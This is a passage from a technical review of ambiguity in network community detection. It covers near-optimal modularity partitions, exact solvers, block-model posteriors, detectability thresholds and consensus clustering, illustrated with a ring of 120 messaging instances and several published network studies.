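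For each network, they ran Louvain 1,000 times and improved each result by moving single nodes until no move raised the score. They then generated a million candidates by randomly changing these partitions, and kept those that scored within 1% of the best score found. Their near-optimal set therefore has an explicit tolerance, which the *T. pallidum* study lacks.

All 18 brain networks had many near-optimal partitions. Rubinov and Sporns describe the distances between these partitions as substantial, even though they were much smaller than in randomized versions of the same networks, which had very few near-optimal partitions. The brain networks therefore give some support to both sides of the argument about the peak. Their good partitions resemble one another more than those of a random network, but can still differ considerably in which group they assign a region to.

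To find the stable part, Rubinov and Sporns looked for links that lay inside a group in more than 90% of the partitions they examined. These links formed four modules, including the default network, and the modules broadly matched earlier findings. The other 41 regions, or 37% of the total, did not belong consistently to any module. The calculation pooled the 18 sites, and partitions from different sites differed more than partitions of a single site's network, so this inconsistency should not all be attributed to near-ties in modularity. Some of the 41 regions may belong clearly to one module at each site, but to different modules at different sites.

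Two of their other results help explain when degeneracy occurs. They built an artificial network of 100 nodes in four perfectly separate modules and gradually randomized it. At first the network had essentially one near-optimal partition. The number of near-optimal partitions peaked as the modules were dissolving, then fell. This is compatible with the argument that more modular networks have more near-ties, because that argument depends on having many modules. With four equal and unlinked groups, ordinary modularity is 0.75 and any merger lowers it by 0.125, far outside a tolerance of 1%. A single merger fits within that tolerance only when there are about 15 or more such groups.

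Many brain studies keep only the strongest links and ignore their weights. When Rubinov and Sporns kept only the strongest 10% of positive links, they found many more near-optimal partitions than with the full weights, and these partitions had more modules on average. An analyst who reduces a message log to a list of who contacted whom may likewise create some of the ambiguity by discarding information.

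### Ten runs of Leiden on a knowledge graph

None of these studies states how much the number of groups varies among good partitions of the same network. Good and colleagues plot the distribution of this number for *T. pallidum* but don't discuss it, and Rubinov and Sporns report only averages. Hossain and Sarıyüce do give a range, which they found by running Leiden ten times with different random seeds on knowledge graphs that GraphRAG had built from three collections of documents.

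For the collection of podcast transcripts, the number of groups ranged from 2,550 to 2,584 across runs, a difference of about 1.3%. The largest group ranged from 780 to 1,069 nodes, a difference of 37%. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.94. On this evidence, the number of groups was much more stable than the makeup of at least the largest group.

The small spread in the number of groups is consistent with the large share of single-link nodes in these graphs, since such nodes can change groups without changing the number of groups. These nodes alone are less likely to explain a difference of 289 nodes in the largest group. Larger blocks of nodes probably moved, or some groups merged while others split.

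Hossain and Sarıyüce misread the index of 0.94 as disagreement on about 6% of node pairs. The ring's two best partitions have an index of 0.40 but disagree on 8.4% of pairs, not the 60% that this reading would imply. In a graph with thousands of mostly small groups, nearly all pairs are in different groups in every run, so an index of 0.94 probably corresponds to disagreement on far fewer than 6% of all pairs.

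Hossain and Sarıyüce also compared the nodes GraphRAG retrieved to answer questions under different seeds. On average, two runs shared 73% of all the nodes that either one retrieved. A fairly small disagreement between partitions can therefore change a good deal of the material that a language model receives.

The test has some limits as a measure of degeneracy. Hossain and Sarıyüce don't report the modularity of the ten runs, so we can't tell what tolerance would include them all. Ten runs of one algorithm also give only a lower bound on the variation, and the Louvain results on *T. pallidum* suggest that this bound may be far below the true variation. Finally, the paper lists only 291 and 301 communities for the podcast data at the two hierarchy levels used as its main baselines, and the stability of the much larger count may not carry over to those levels.

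### Collaboration networks and rounded weights

Morea and De Stefano (2025), in *A comprehensive framework for solution space exploration in community detection*, studied organizations that worked together on EU-funded hydrogen projects. Their network has 648 organizations and 6,157 links, weighted by funding. They shuffled the order of the nodes before each run and counted the different partitions each algorithm returned.

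Louvain returned a new partition in every one of 29 runs. Walktrap, a method based on short random walks, returned the same partition in all 18 of its runs. These counts don't measure how much the partitions differ, because Morea and De Stefano count two partitions as different if even one organization changes groups. The 29 Louvain partitions could therefore be almost the same. Walktrap's single result shows only that the algorithm is consistent, and other partitions may fit the data just as well.

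Morea's study of hidden optima appears to use the same network as its real-world case. His search found additional high-modularity partitions, including some with higher modularity than repeated runs of Louvain had reached. Most of the structure was stable across these partitions, which differed mainly in how they grouped a small set of nodes.

Morea also concludes that the near-optimal partitions differ in their number of groups. He bases this on a plot of modularity against Γ, which he describes as the number of communities. In his paper on partition maps, however, Γ is the sum of the squared group sizes, which can vary while the number of groups stays the same. For example, the ring can be divided into 22 groups by combining two pairs of neighbouring teams, which gives a sum of 700, or by combining three teams into one group, which gives 750. If the plot uses the sum of squares, it shows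 that group sizes vary but doesn't prove that the number of groups does. Morea gives no range for the number of groups.

Rounding the weights could create or remove ties in this network because its best partitions differ in modularity by only about 0.00001. Morea argues that if the data don't justify three decimals, a unique best partition at that precision may be an artefact. This is a good reason not to attach much importance to exact ties, but rounding matters less to an analyst who uses a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, partitions that differ by 0.00001 will nearly all be in the near-optimal set however one rounds the weights.

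### How much is known about each kind of ambiguity

The table compares the ring with the real networks.

| Source | Network | Disagreement about membership | Disagreement about the number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Ring of 120 instances | The two best partitions are 2 bits apart | 12 to 24 groups within 0.0038 of the best score |
| Good and colleagues | Metabolism of *T. pallidum*, 482 nodes | Large, and mostly about the largest groups | Plotted but not analysed |
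| Rubinov and Sporns | 18 brain networks, 112 regions each | 41 regions without a consistent module, partly because sites differ | Only averages reported |
| Hossain and Sarıyüce | Knowledge graph of podcasts | Adjusted Rand index of 0.94; largest group of 780 to 1,069 nodes | 2,550 to 2,584 groups |
| Morea | Research collaborations | Concentrated in a small set of nodes | Claimed, but without a range |

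It is well established that near-optimal partitions of real networks differ in membership, although the differences range from a few uncertain nodes to the makeup of the largest groups. The evidence that they differ in number of groups is much weaker. Among these networks, only the podcast graph has a reported range of counts, and its count varied by about 1%, compared with a factor of two on the ring.

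Most of these studies never measured the number of groups, so they don't prove that the number in a real network is largely undetermined or that it is fixed.

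## Three sources of ambiguity: the search, the evidence and the system

Two good partitions of the same network can differ for three reasons. The algorithm may have missed the best partition, which an exact solver can reveal. There may be too little data, or it may be too noisy, in which case the difference should shrink as more data come in. Or the system may have several real structures, such as teams inside departments, and then the difference remains however much data one collects. An analyst who gets 17 groups from one run on the message log and 14 from another needs to know the cause, because a better solver won't help if the problem is a short log.

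### Missing the best partition

*Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda, 2023) compares eight heuristics with an exact method on 20 random graphs and 60 real networks with at most 2,812 links. The exact method gives each pair of nodes a variable that is 0 if they share a group and 1 if they don't. Constraints ensure that if A is with B and B is with C, then A is also with C. The solver searches for the partition with the highest score and stops once it has proved that no other partition has a higher score.

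On average, the heuristics returned an optimal partition for 19.4% of the networks. Some very weak methods lower this average, including one that never found an optimum and returned partitions with negative modularity for 45 networks. The best heuristic, Combo, found an optimal partition for 55% of the networks, Leiden for 36.2% and Louvain for 18.7%.

Aref and colleagues measured how similar the suboptimal partitions were to an optimal one using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which, like the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. For every heuristic except Combo, many of the suboptimal partitions had an AMI below 0.6, even when compared with the nearest optimal partition. Some partitions that scored within 5% of the maximum were also quite dissimilar to every optimal partition.

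A quarter of these networks were random graphs, which have no communities. *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms* (Aref and Mostajabdaveh, 2023) repeated the comparison on 54 real networks and 50 synthetic ones with built-in communities. On these networks, the average heuristic found an optimum 43.9% of the time, so the success rate depends heavily on the choice of networks. Near-optimal partitions were still often very different from any optimal one.

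An analyst can rule out this source of disagreement for a network as small as the ring, which has 264 links. *The Bayan Algorithm* (Aref, Chheda and Mostajabdaveh, 2022) describes an exact solver that handles up to about 3,000 links on an ordinary computer. For larger networks, the solver can return a partition and a limit on how far its score may be from the maximum.

The exact solutions were unique for 89% of the 80 networks. Aref and colleagues argue from this that many competing partitions may result from the failure to maximize modularity, rather than from modularity itself. This doesn't follow, because other partitions can have almost the same modularity as a unique optimum, as they do on the ring of 20 teams.

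The same thing happens in one of their own networks, which consists of one person's Facebook friends. Its best partition has 28 groups and scores 0.7157714, while Combo returned a partition with only 13 groups that scored 0.7157709. The scores differ by 0.0000005, but a single link in a network of this size contributes at least 0.00035. The numbers of groups differ by much more than the 1% in the podcast graph.

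However, the two Facebook partitions are otherwise similar, with an AMI of 0.949. Merging two groups that have no links between them barely lowers the quality score if both are tiny, and doesn't lower it at all if one is a person without any links. The additional groups are therefore probably small fragments at the edge of the network. An analyst could ignore them when studying who belongs with whom, but not when counting groups.

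Aref and colleagues also report two optimal partitions of a map of US states that tie exactly but have an AMI of only 0.34. They explain that one partition combines five groups of the other, but this can't be the full explanation. Merging five groups changes Q by the sum of the changes from the ten pairwise mergers, and no pairwise merger can raise Q in an optimal partition. If merging all five leaves Q unchanged, each pairwise merger must too. There would then be at least 52 optimal partitions instead of two.

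Heuristics can get stuck even when the communities are clear. *The stochastic block model has the overlap graph property for modularity* (Bhamidi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which the researcher "plants" a partition by assigning nodes to groups, then draws links at random with probabilities that depend on the two nodes' groups. Suppose there are four equal groups and 90% of links fall inside them. In a large network with enough links, the planted partition has a modularity of about 0.65, and a "decoy" that merges two of the groups has 0.54. A search that starts at the decoy, moves one node at a time and never uses more than four groups can reach the planted partition only by passing through partitions with a modularity of at most 0.51.

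An algorithm that accepts only improvements will therefore stay at the decoy. Bhamidi and colleagues also proved that a random search that sometimes accepts a lower score can take time that grows exponentially with network size. Louvain and Leiden can escape some of these traps because they also move whole groups.

### Communities in random networks

An exact solver finds the best partition of whatever network it receives, including one with no communities. *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection* (Peixoto, 2021) gives the example of a network of 1,000 nodes with five links each, placed at random. Maximizing modularity divides it into 15 groups that look like clear communities.

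Modularity corrects for chance only when the partition is chosen before anyone sees the links. In a random network, such a partition will score close to zero. Maximization uses the links to pick the best of an astronomical number of partitions, which is like testing thousands of hypotheses on the same data and reporting only the most impressive result.

Peixoto also maximized the modularity of 263 real networks and of randomized versions in which each node kept its number of links. The number of groups in the randomized version correlated strongly with the number in the original. The count may therefore depend largely on a network's size and number of links rather than on its communities.

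The ring's modularity is higher than we would expect from a random network. Bhamidi and colleagues cite results that the modularity of a random network is of the order of one divided by the square root of the average number of links per node. The average on the ring is 4.4, which gives roughly 0.5, and the ring scores 0.87. This is only evidence that the links aren't random. The 24 teams and the twelve pairs both score far above 0.5, so we can't use this comparison to choose between them.

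Peixoto distinguishes describing a network from inferring how it arose. A description is enough for a microchip designer who wants to divide a circuit into parts with few connections between them, because it doesn't matter why the connections are there. Someone who wants to explain the connections needs an inference. His test is whether the conclusions would be less useful if the network turned out to be completely random. They would be just as useful to an operator who wants to put instances that exchange many messages on the same server, but would surely be less useful to an analyst who wants to know how many agents there are.

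### Probabilities for partitions and for the number of groups

Inference with a stochastic block model starts from the probability that a given partition would produce the observed network. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the partition:

P(partition | network) = P(network | partition) × P(partition) / P(network)

P(partition) is the prior, the probability assigned to the partition before seeing the network. The result is the posterior. The posterior probability that there are, say, three groups is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all partitions with three groups.

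We can do this by hand for four instances. Suppose that in one day A exchanged messages with B, and C with D, and no other pair was in contact. We can use a simple block model in which pairs in the same group have one probability of contact on any day and pairs in different groups have another. We don't know either probability, so we treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

If a partition has N_in pairs inside groups, of which e_in were in contact, this assumption makes every number of contacts from 0 to N_in equally likely. Given the number, every choice of pairs is also equally likely. The same holds for the N_out pairs in different groups, of which e_out were in contact. Writing C(N, e) for the number of ways to choose e pairs from N, we get

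P(network | partition) = 1 / [(N_in + 1) C(N_in, e_in)] × 1 / [(N_out + 1) C(N_out, e_out)]

For the partition that puts A with B and C with D, both pairs inside groups were in contact and none of the four other pairs were, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/5, or 1/15. For a single group of four, it is 1/7 × 1/15, or 1/105. The table gives the results for all 15 partitions, treated as equally likely beforehand. The last column assumes a second day with the same contacts.

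| Number of groups | Number of partitions | Prior | After one day | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 7 | 46.7% | 57.6% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 40.0% | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

One day of messages barely moves the probability that there are two groups from its prior value. After ten such days, that probability is within about three ten-billionths of 1. The modularity of the partition into two pairs is 0.5 with either one day of data or ten.

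The prior in this example treats all partitions as equally likely, which favours two or three groups because most partitions of four things have two or three groups. In large networks, uniform priors strongly favour a large number of groups, and Peixoto criticizes them for this. He prefers priors that favour a partition with many groups only if it shortens the description of the whole network. Describing the groups takes some bits, but knowing them reduces the number of bits needed to describe the links. In a random network, this reduction is smaller than the number of bits needed to describe the groups, so the method should return a single group.

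A program can't check every partition of a real network, so it usually draws a sample from the posterior instead. In one of Peixoto's synthetic networks with 30 planted groups, maximizing modularity found 18 groups, while fitting a block model recovered all 30.

### What a gap in modularity is worth as evidence

Modularity has a closer connection with block models than this contrast suggests. In 2016, Newman published a paper called *Community detection in networks*, the same main title as the user guide. It deals with the planted partition model, in which all groups are statistically alike. The model has two parameters. The first, ω_in, is the number of links inside groups divided by the number expected under random rewiring, and ω_out is the same ratio for links between groups. Newman showed that

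log P(network | partition) = m log(ω_in/ω_out) × Q_γ + constant

where m is again the number of links, the logarithms are natural, and the constant is the same for every partition. The resolution parameter is no longer a free choice:

γ = (ω_in − ω_out) / (log ω_in − log ω_out)

If we knew ω_in and ω_out, maximizing modularity with this γ would give the most likely partition. We usually don't, so Newman suggests starting with γ = 1, finding the best partition, estimating ω_in and ω_out from it, and repeating the search with the resulting γ. His estimates of γ for eight real networks ranged from 0.59 to 3.63, so the usual choice of 1 is often wrong.

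On the ring, the first search returns the twelve pairs, which give ω_in = 11.5 and ω_out = 0.050, so γ = 2.1. At γ = 2.1, the 24 teams have the highest score. They give ω_in = 21.8 and ω_out = 0.095, so γ = 4.0. The next search returns the 24 teams again, and the procedure stops. With these values, merging two neighbouring teams lowers Q_γ by 0.0101 and makes the observed network about two million times less likely. The many near-ties at γ = 1 therefore came largely from a poorly chosen γ, not from a shortage of messages.

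Because of the factor m in Newman's formula, a small gap in modularity is not necessarily weak evidence. If we multiply all the weights in a network by 1,000, every partition keeps its score, because e/m and d/2m don't change, but the difference in log-likelihood between two partitions becomes 1,000 times as large. On the ring, which has 264 links, a gap of 0.0001 in Q_γ gives odds of only 1.15 to 1. If each link stood for 1,000 independent messages, the same gap would give odds of about 10⁶² to 1.

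However, these odds assume that the messages are independent, which is a strong assumption because one request may lead to a long series of replies. If messages come in exchanges of 20 and only the exchanges are independent, the odds fall from 10⁶² to about 1,300 to 1. Weighting the links by characters instead of messages would also increase m greatly without adding any evidence.

The formula has other limits. Newman points out that modularity implicitly assumes that groups are similar and may do badly when they differ. Peixoto goes further, arguing that the equivalence holds only if all groups have the same total degree and we already know the parameters. The 24 teams meet the first condition, but would not if the system also included the group of 60 instances from the earlier example.

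### The detectability threshold

Sometimes the links contain too little information for any method. Consider large networks with q equal groups and an average of c links per node. Suppose two nodes in the same group have a link with probability c_in/n and two nodes in different groups with probability c_out/n. The signal-to-noise ratio is

snr = (c_in − c_out) / (q√c)

For up to four groups, no method does better than chance when this ratio is below 1. With two groups and ten links per node, for example, a node at the threshold has on average about 6.6 links to its own group and 3.4 to the other. Such a network has real communities, since two members of the same group are almost twice as likely to be linked as two members of different groups, but nobody can recover them from the links alone. Collecting four times as many independent links from the same process would double the ratio.

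Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Detector-Output Instability near the Kesten-Stigum Boundary*, measured how much the output of belief propagation varies around this threshold. In this algorithm, nodes repeatedly update their group probabilities based on those of their neighbours. In networks with three planted groups, the mean VI between outputs was 0.00 bits at a ratio of 0.75, 3.05 bits at 1.10 and 0.36 bits at 2.20. Just above the threshold, the outputs therefore differed almost as much as two unrelated partitions into three equal groups, which are 3.17 bits apart.

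The perfect agreement below the threshold comes from a rule in the program, which returns a single group whenever the probabilities are nearly uniform. When Alpay and Başaran removed this rule in networks with two groups, the outputs below the threshold were between 1.8 and 2 bits apart, close to the 2 bits for unrelated partitions. Agreement between runs can therefore mean that the data contain no usable information about the groups.

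Too little computing time also caused some of the disagreement just above the threshold. In a longer experiment with two groups, the outputs at ratios of 1.05 and 1.10 were still about 1.5 bits apart after 2,500 iterations, but only a third of the runs had converged, and those agreed completely. At ratios from 1.15 to 1.30, nearly all runs converged, yet the outputs remained 1.31 to 1.24 bits apart. The study generally pools outputs from several random networks, so part of this distance may reflect differences between the networks rather than multiple solutions for the same network.

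Far above the threshold, theory supports the idea that more data reduce the disagreement. Bhamidi and colleagues proved that in a block model with enough links, every partition that scores close enough to the maximum is close to the planted one. In the example with four groups and 90% of links inside them, a partition that scores within 0.01 of the maximum can misplace at most about 0.6% of the nodes, plus an error that shrinks as links per node increase. The result covers only partitions with no more groups than the planted one, so it doesn't rule out near-optimal partitions with more groups.

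The test requires more data about the same system. Adding teams to the ring also produces more data, but it increases the number of near-optimal partitions. For the message log, the analyst should instead record the same 120 instances for longer and check whether the partitions from different runs become more similar.

### Several real structures in one system

Suppose the 120 instances still work in 24 teams of five, but the teams now belong to four departments of six teams each. Over a month, each pair of teammates exchanges 600 messages, each pair from different teams in the same department exchanges 30, and each pair from different departments exchanges 5. Each instance then exchanges 3,600 messages, including 2,400 with its teammates and 750 with other teams in its department.

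The partition into 24 teams scores 2,400/3,600 − 1/24, or 0.625. The partition into four departments scores 3,150/3,600 − 1/4, which is also 0.625. An exact solver would find this tie. More data would confirm it, since a second month with the same rates would double every weight and leave both scores unchanged.

It makes little sense to ask which partition is correct here, because we know all three message rates and nothing more we could learn about the messages would be a reason to choose one level over the other. A general block model with a separate rate for each pair of groups can represent both levels at once. It uses the 24 teams as its groups, but the departments are just as real and can be identified from the rates between teams.

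Some disagreements between partitions, however, persist with more data because of how the score works. Merging any two teams in the same department leaves Q unchanged in this example, so all 203⁴ (about 1.7 billion) ways of grouping the teams within departments tie, with anywhere from 4 to 24 groups. A partition that splits every department in half also scores 0.625, although no difference in message rates corresponds to those halves. In the original ring, the two ways to pair the teams would also stay tied at γ = 1, however much data the analyst collected. Before concluding that a system has several structures, one should therefore check that each partition corresponds to a measurable difference in rates.

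Varying γ helps with this check but isn't enough. The departments are best for γ between 0.17 and 1, and the teams for γ between 1 and 20. Each level is best over a wide range, but so were the ring's twelve pairs.

A block model does not guarantee a single answer either. Good and colleagues suggested generative models, which include block models, as one way to reduce modularity's problems, but likelihoods and posteriors can also be degenerate. Peixoto acknowledges that very different partitions can fit a network about equally well in an inferential analysis. He sees an advantage in being able to treat them as competing hypotheses and compare their probabilities. He takes too many such partitions as a sign that the model fits the network poorly.

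Researchers sometimes try to settle such questions by comparing partitions with known attributes of the nodes, such as the departments in an organization chart. A synthetic network has a true partition because the researcher planted it, but a real network has no planted partition. In their work on Bayan, Aref and colleagues compare the partitions from 29 algorithms with the node attributes of five well-known networks, but decline to treat the attributes as ground truth. They cite Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2017) on this practice. An attribute is at most one of many influences on which nodes are linked. If a partition doesn't match it, the algorithm may have failed, or the attribute may have little to do with the links.

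The same problem would apply to an organization chart for the 120 instances, which would match one partition perfectly if it listed the 24 teams and another if it listed only the four departments. Either match would confirm that the groups correspond to something outside the log, as language did for the Belgian phone customers, but it wouldn't make the other partition wrong.

### Methods that always return one answer

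A method whose output is unique by definition would avoid these ties. Hossain and Sarıyüce propose one for GraphRAG, replacing Leiden with k-core decomposition. A k-core is a largest possible connected part of a network in which every node has at least k neighbours within that part. A program finds the k-cores by repeatedly removing nodes with fewer than k remaining links until no such nodes are left. The order of removal doesn't affect the result, so every run gives the same cores.

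On the ring, every instance has at least four links, so the whole ring is a single 4-core. There is no 5-core, because removing the instances with only four links leaves the others with fewer than five. If we delete the 24 links between teams, each team becomes a separate 4-core. The method finds one group with those links and 24 groups without them, and both results are perfectly reproducible. Each result is unique because the definition of a k-core determines it, but that definition only counts neighbours and ignores how sparse the links between teams are.

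Hossain and Sarıyüce also claim that adding or removing a few links affects only a proportional number of nodes. This is false in general, because a unique answer can depend on a single link. For example, a cycle of 10,000 nodes is a 2-core, since every node has two neighbours. Removing one link turns it into a chain, and peeling the chain from its ends removes all 10,000 nodes from the 2-core.

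## Consensus partitions, representative partitions and distributions over the count

An analyst who wants one answer without changing the definition of a group can collect many good partitions and combine them. *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2012) describes the best-known way to do this. The method works with any algorithm that accepts weighted networks and returns a partition with a definite number of groups. On the ring, that number can be 24, 12, 8 or 6, depending on which partitions the analyst happened to collect and on one setting of the method.

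### How consensus clustering works

The procedure starts by running the same algorithm many times on the same network. From the resulting partitions, the analyst builds a co-assignment matrix, whose entries give the fraction of runs that put each pair of nodes in the same group. The analyst then sets every entry below a chosen threshold to zero. If a node loses all its entries this way, Lancichinetti and Fortunato reconnect it to the nodes with which it had the highest values.

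The analyst then treats the table as a weighted network and runs the same algorithm on it as many times as before. If all the runs agree, their common result is the consensus partition. Otherwise, the analyst builds a new table from the new partitions and repeats the procedure. Lancichinetti and Fortunato typically needed only one iteration.

In the new network, nodes that are nearly always grouped together have heavy links, while nodes grouped together only by chance have weak links or none. The groups should be easier to find than in the original network. Consensus partitions aren't meant to raise modularity, and Lancichinetti and Fortunato say they usually don't improve on the best value found. They see little point in maximizing modularity, because doing so can merge clearly separate groups.

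They tested accuracy on LFR networks, which are artificial networks with planted communities, where community sizes and numbers of links vary as they do in many real networks. The networks had 1,000 or 5,000 nodes, an average of 20 links per node, and communities of 10 to 50 nodes. For each level of difficulty, they generated 100 networks and ran each algorithm 150 times on each network. They compared the results with the planted partition using normalized mutual information, which is similar to the AMI but doesn't correct for chance.

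For all four algorithms shown, the consensus was closer to the planted partition than the individual runs were on average. The gain was largest for an old greedy method that starts to fail when about 40% of a node's links leave its community. Louvain starts to fail at about 70%. Using more than about 50 runs changed little. The comparison somewhat favors consensus clustering, because an analyst with 150 partitions would normally keep the highest-scoring one instead of an average one.

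The stability tests do use the highest-scoring partition. Lancichinetti and Fortunato collected 20 batches of runs on a 453-node biological network of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They took the highest-scoring partition and the consensus partition from each batch and checked how well each kind agreed across batches. The consensus partitions agreed better for five of six algorithms, and the difference was small for the sixth. A network of 5,696 physics papers gave a similar result.

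High stability is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned a single group would be perfectly stable. Lancichinetti and Fortunato therefore also checked whether the consensus resembled the partitions it came from. The consensus was often closer to those partitions than they were to one another, except when a high threshold broke the network into small pieces.

The best threshold depended on the algorithm. It was low for Louvain, between 0.5 and 0.7 for simulated annealing, and fairly high for the greedy method. These values come from networks where the correct partitions were known.

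### The consensus on the ring

Suppose an analyst samples all 103,682 partitions of the ring into single teams and neighbouring pairs, each equally often. Teammates are grouped together in every partition. A given pair of neighbouring teams is grouped together in 28,657 of them (27.6%), and teams further apart are never grouped together. A threshold of one half removes every link between teams and leaves 24 separate cliques, so the consensus has 24 groups.

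The partition returned by the consensus is the answer most people would want, but it has the lowest score of all the sampled partitions. The consensus returns it because each particular merger is uncommon, even though nearly every partition contains several.

A threshold of 0.2 keeps the links between neighbouring teams. In the original network, two neighbouring teams had one link between them, compared with ten inside each team. In the co-assignment matrix, each of the 25 pairs of instances from two neighbouring teams has a weight of 0.276, for a total of 6.9. Maximizing modularity on this matrix gives eight groups of three teams, although no sampled partition has eight groups or puts three teams together. These groups can be placed around the ring in three equally good ways, so the runs disagree and the procedure continues.

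If a perfect optimizer finds each of the two best partitions equally often, every pair of neighbouring teams is together in exactly half of the sample. A threshold above one half then returns the 24 teams as separate groups, a partition that scores 0.8674, lower than the 0.8712 of both inputs. With a threshold of one half or less, four partitions of the matrix tie for best. Each has six groups of four teams, and they differ only in where the groups are placed.

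| Sampled partitions | Neighbouring teams together | Groups with a higher threshold | Groups after the first re-clustering with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 103,682, equally often | 27.6% | 24 | 8, with three tied placements |
| The two best, equally often | 50% | 24 | 6, with four tied placements |

In practice, the runs are unlikely to split exactly in half. If 51 of 100 runs return one pairing and 49 return the other, a threshold of one half keeps only the first pairing's mergers, so the consensus is the first pairing, with twelve groups. A second analyst with another 100 runs has about an even chance of getting the other pairing.

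Van Kuppevelt, Bakhshi and colleagues (2021), in *Community membership consistency applied to corporate board interlock networks*, choose the threshold whose consensus partition has the highest modularity. On the ring, this rule would select the 24 teams in both of the table's cases, because the partitions into eight and six groups score only 0.845 and 0.811. In the example with 51 runs, it would select the twelve pairs.

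Some researchers use no threshold. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (Betzel, 2020) describes a version that subtracts the average co-assignment from every entry, so that only pairs placed together more often than average count in favour of a group. On the ring, this gives the same results as a low threshold: eight groups for the full sample and six for the two best partitions.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato use a network in which each clique has links to about 20 others to explain why a threshold can recover merged cliques. Each run of modularity maximization joins a clique to only about two of these neighbours, and which two varies between runs. Any two neighbouring cliques therefore share a community in about 10% of the partitions, so a threshold above 10% separates them. Averaging removes arbitrary mergers only if there are many alternatives. But each team on the ring has only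 two neighbours, so the same merger keeps recurring.

Another approach defines the consensus as the median partition, the one with the smallest total distance to the samples. *Parallel Algorithms for Median Consensus Clustering in Complex Networks* (Hussain, Halappanavar and colleagues, 2024) measures distance by the number of node pairs that are grouped together in one partition but not in the other. For the full sample from the ring, the median is again the 24 teams, because no two neighbouring teams are merged in more than half of the samples.

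For the two best partitions, the median doesn't narrow the choice. Merging two neighbouring teams brings a partition 25 pairs closer to one of the two and takes it 25 pairs further from the other. All 103,682 partitions into single teams and neighbouring pairs therefore have the same total distance from the two, 600 pairs, and each is a median. Hussain and colleagues advise grouping similar input partitions and computing a separate consensus for each group. On the ring, this would return the two inputs.

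### Consensus in a random network

Peixoto argues that agreement between many partitions isn't evidence that the groups are real. He combined 100,000 maximum-modularity partitions of a small network whose links he had placed at random. The partitions varied but agreed substantially, and nothing in the consensus indicated that the network was random.

Once a random network has been generated, its links are fixed, and some partitions score higher than others, just as they would in a network with real communities. Repeated searches keep finding these high-scoring partitions. More searches on the same network can show which partitions score well, but not whether a new network generated by the same process would have the same groups.

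Some researchers have tried to get around this by sampling partitions with a probability that rises with modularity, instead of searching for the maximum. In a large random network, the samples become unrelated at a certain setting. Peixoto replies that a lack of consensus among samples doesn't prove that a network is random, and that little is known about how this test behaves in real networks of limited size.

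The best defence of consensus comes from Peixoto's own account of inference. Suppose the partitions come from the posterior distribution of a block model, and we want a single estimate with as few errors as possible. The best estimate is the partition with the smallest average error over the posterior, which is a kind of consensus. It can be more accurate than the single most probable partition, because that partition may include accidental assignments that most other probable partitions don't share.

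This defence works, but it depends on where the partitions come from. If a posterior gives most of its probability to a single group, the consensus will also have a single group, so the model provides the protection against finding communities in noise. Consensus clustering applied to modularity has no such protection. Even for a posterior, Peixoto notes that the best estimate depends on how one measures error, and that if the posterior has several distinct peaks, a consensus between them may represent none of them.

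The choice of error measure is particularly important for counting, because the best estimate of who belongs with whom can be a poor estimate of how many groups there are. On the ring, the partition that minimizes errors about pairs has 24 groups, although the average number of groups in the same sample is 17.4.

### Choosing one of the partitions found

Grassetti and Mastrandrea's method, STAR, runs Louvain many times, computes the adjusted Rand index between every two results, and picks the partition with the highest total similarity to the others. If several tie, it picks the one with the highest modularity. The output is always one of the partitions Louvain found, so it can't score below all of them, as a consensus partition can.

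They tested STAR on LFR networks of 1,000 nodes, with 100 networks at each of nine levels of mixing and 150 Louvain runs per network. Where communities were clear, all the methods did well. As the communities became more mixed, consensus clustering agreed best with the planted partition, and STAR agreed almost as well. Choosing the partition with the highest modularity did systematically worse, and so did choosing the one Louvain returned most often. STAR did about as well with 50 runs as with 150. Because this test uses the adjusted Rand index and includes the highest-modularity partition in the comparison, it is stronger evidence for combining partitions than the original accuracy test.

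In a network of 93 companies from the FTSE 100 share index, with links based on how their share prices moved together, STAR chose a partition with four communities, while the partition with the highest modularity had five. Grassetti and Mastrandrea prefer the four because they match industrial sectors better. They call the difference in modularity, 0.0087, negligible, but it is 2.3% of the highest score, so the STAR partition would fall outside the 1% tolerance that Rubinov and Sporns used for brain networks. Whether four is a near-optimal number of communities depends on the tolerance, and Grassetti and Mastrandrea don't set one.

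They also treat consensus clustering as unusable on this network because some of its weights are negative. That is too strict, since the entries of a co-assignment matrix are fractions between 0 and 1 whatever the weights in the original network. The analyst does need versions of modularity suited to both the network and the matrix, and Betzel's variant shows that the two can differ.

In the ring, the partition that STAR selects as most typical in membership usually has a quite untypical number of groups. If an analyst draws 150 of the 103,682 partitions at random, STAR will usually select one with 21 or 22 groups, although only 1.7% of the partitions have 21 or more. This happens because each merger appears in only 27.6% of the partitions, so the partition with the fewest mergers tends to disagree least with the rest.

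### Separating the stable part from the uncertain part

An analyst can report where the good partitions agree instead of choosing one of them. Morea uses the co-assignment matrix to separate a stable core of nodes from the uncertain ones, and his search holds the core fixed while varying the rest. He then divides the uncertain nodes into clusters with no links to one another, so that he can list the options for each cluster separately.

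This saves a lot of work when the uncertain nodes are scattered. The 24 couriers between the teams are each linked to two teams but not to one another. Listing two options for each courier takes 48 steps, although the options combine into 16,777,216 partitions.

On the noisy ring of 50 cliques, this search found many partitions that Louvain rarely returned, and Morea kept every one that scored above the average Louvain run. That is a lenient threshold for calling a partition near-optimal, because an average run may score well below the best partition.

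The method handles ambiguity about membership better than ambiguity about the count. In the original ring, instances always stay with their teammates, and the partitions differ only in which whole teams they merge. If Morea's program treats the instances as a stable core, it copies the core groups from one representative partition, which fixes the number of groups. If it treats them all as uncertain, they form a single cluster of 120 nodes, which has far too many possible partitions to enumerate. A program could avoid both problems by treating each team as one unit and enumerating the mergers, but then it would list the 103,682 partitions again.

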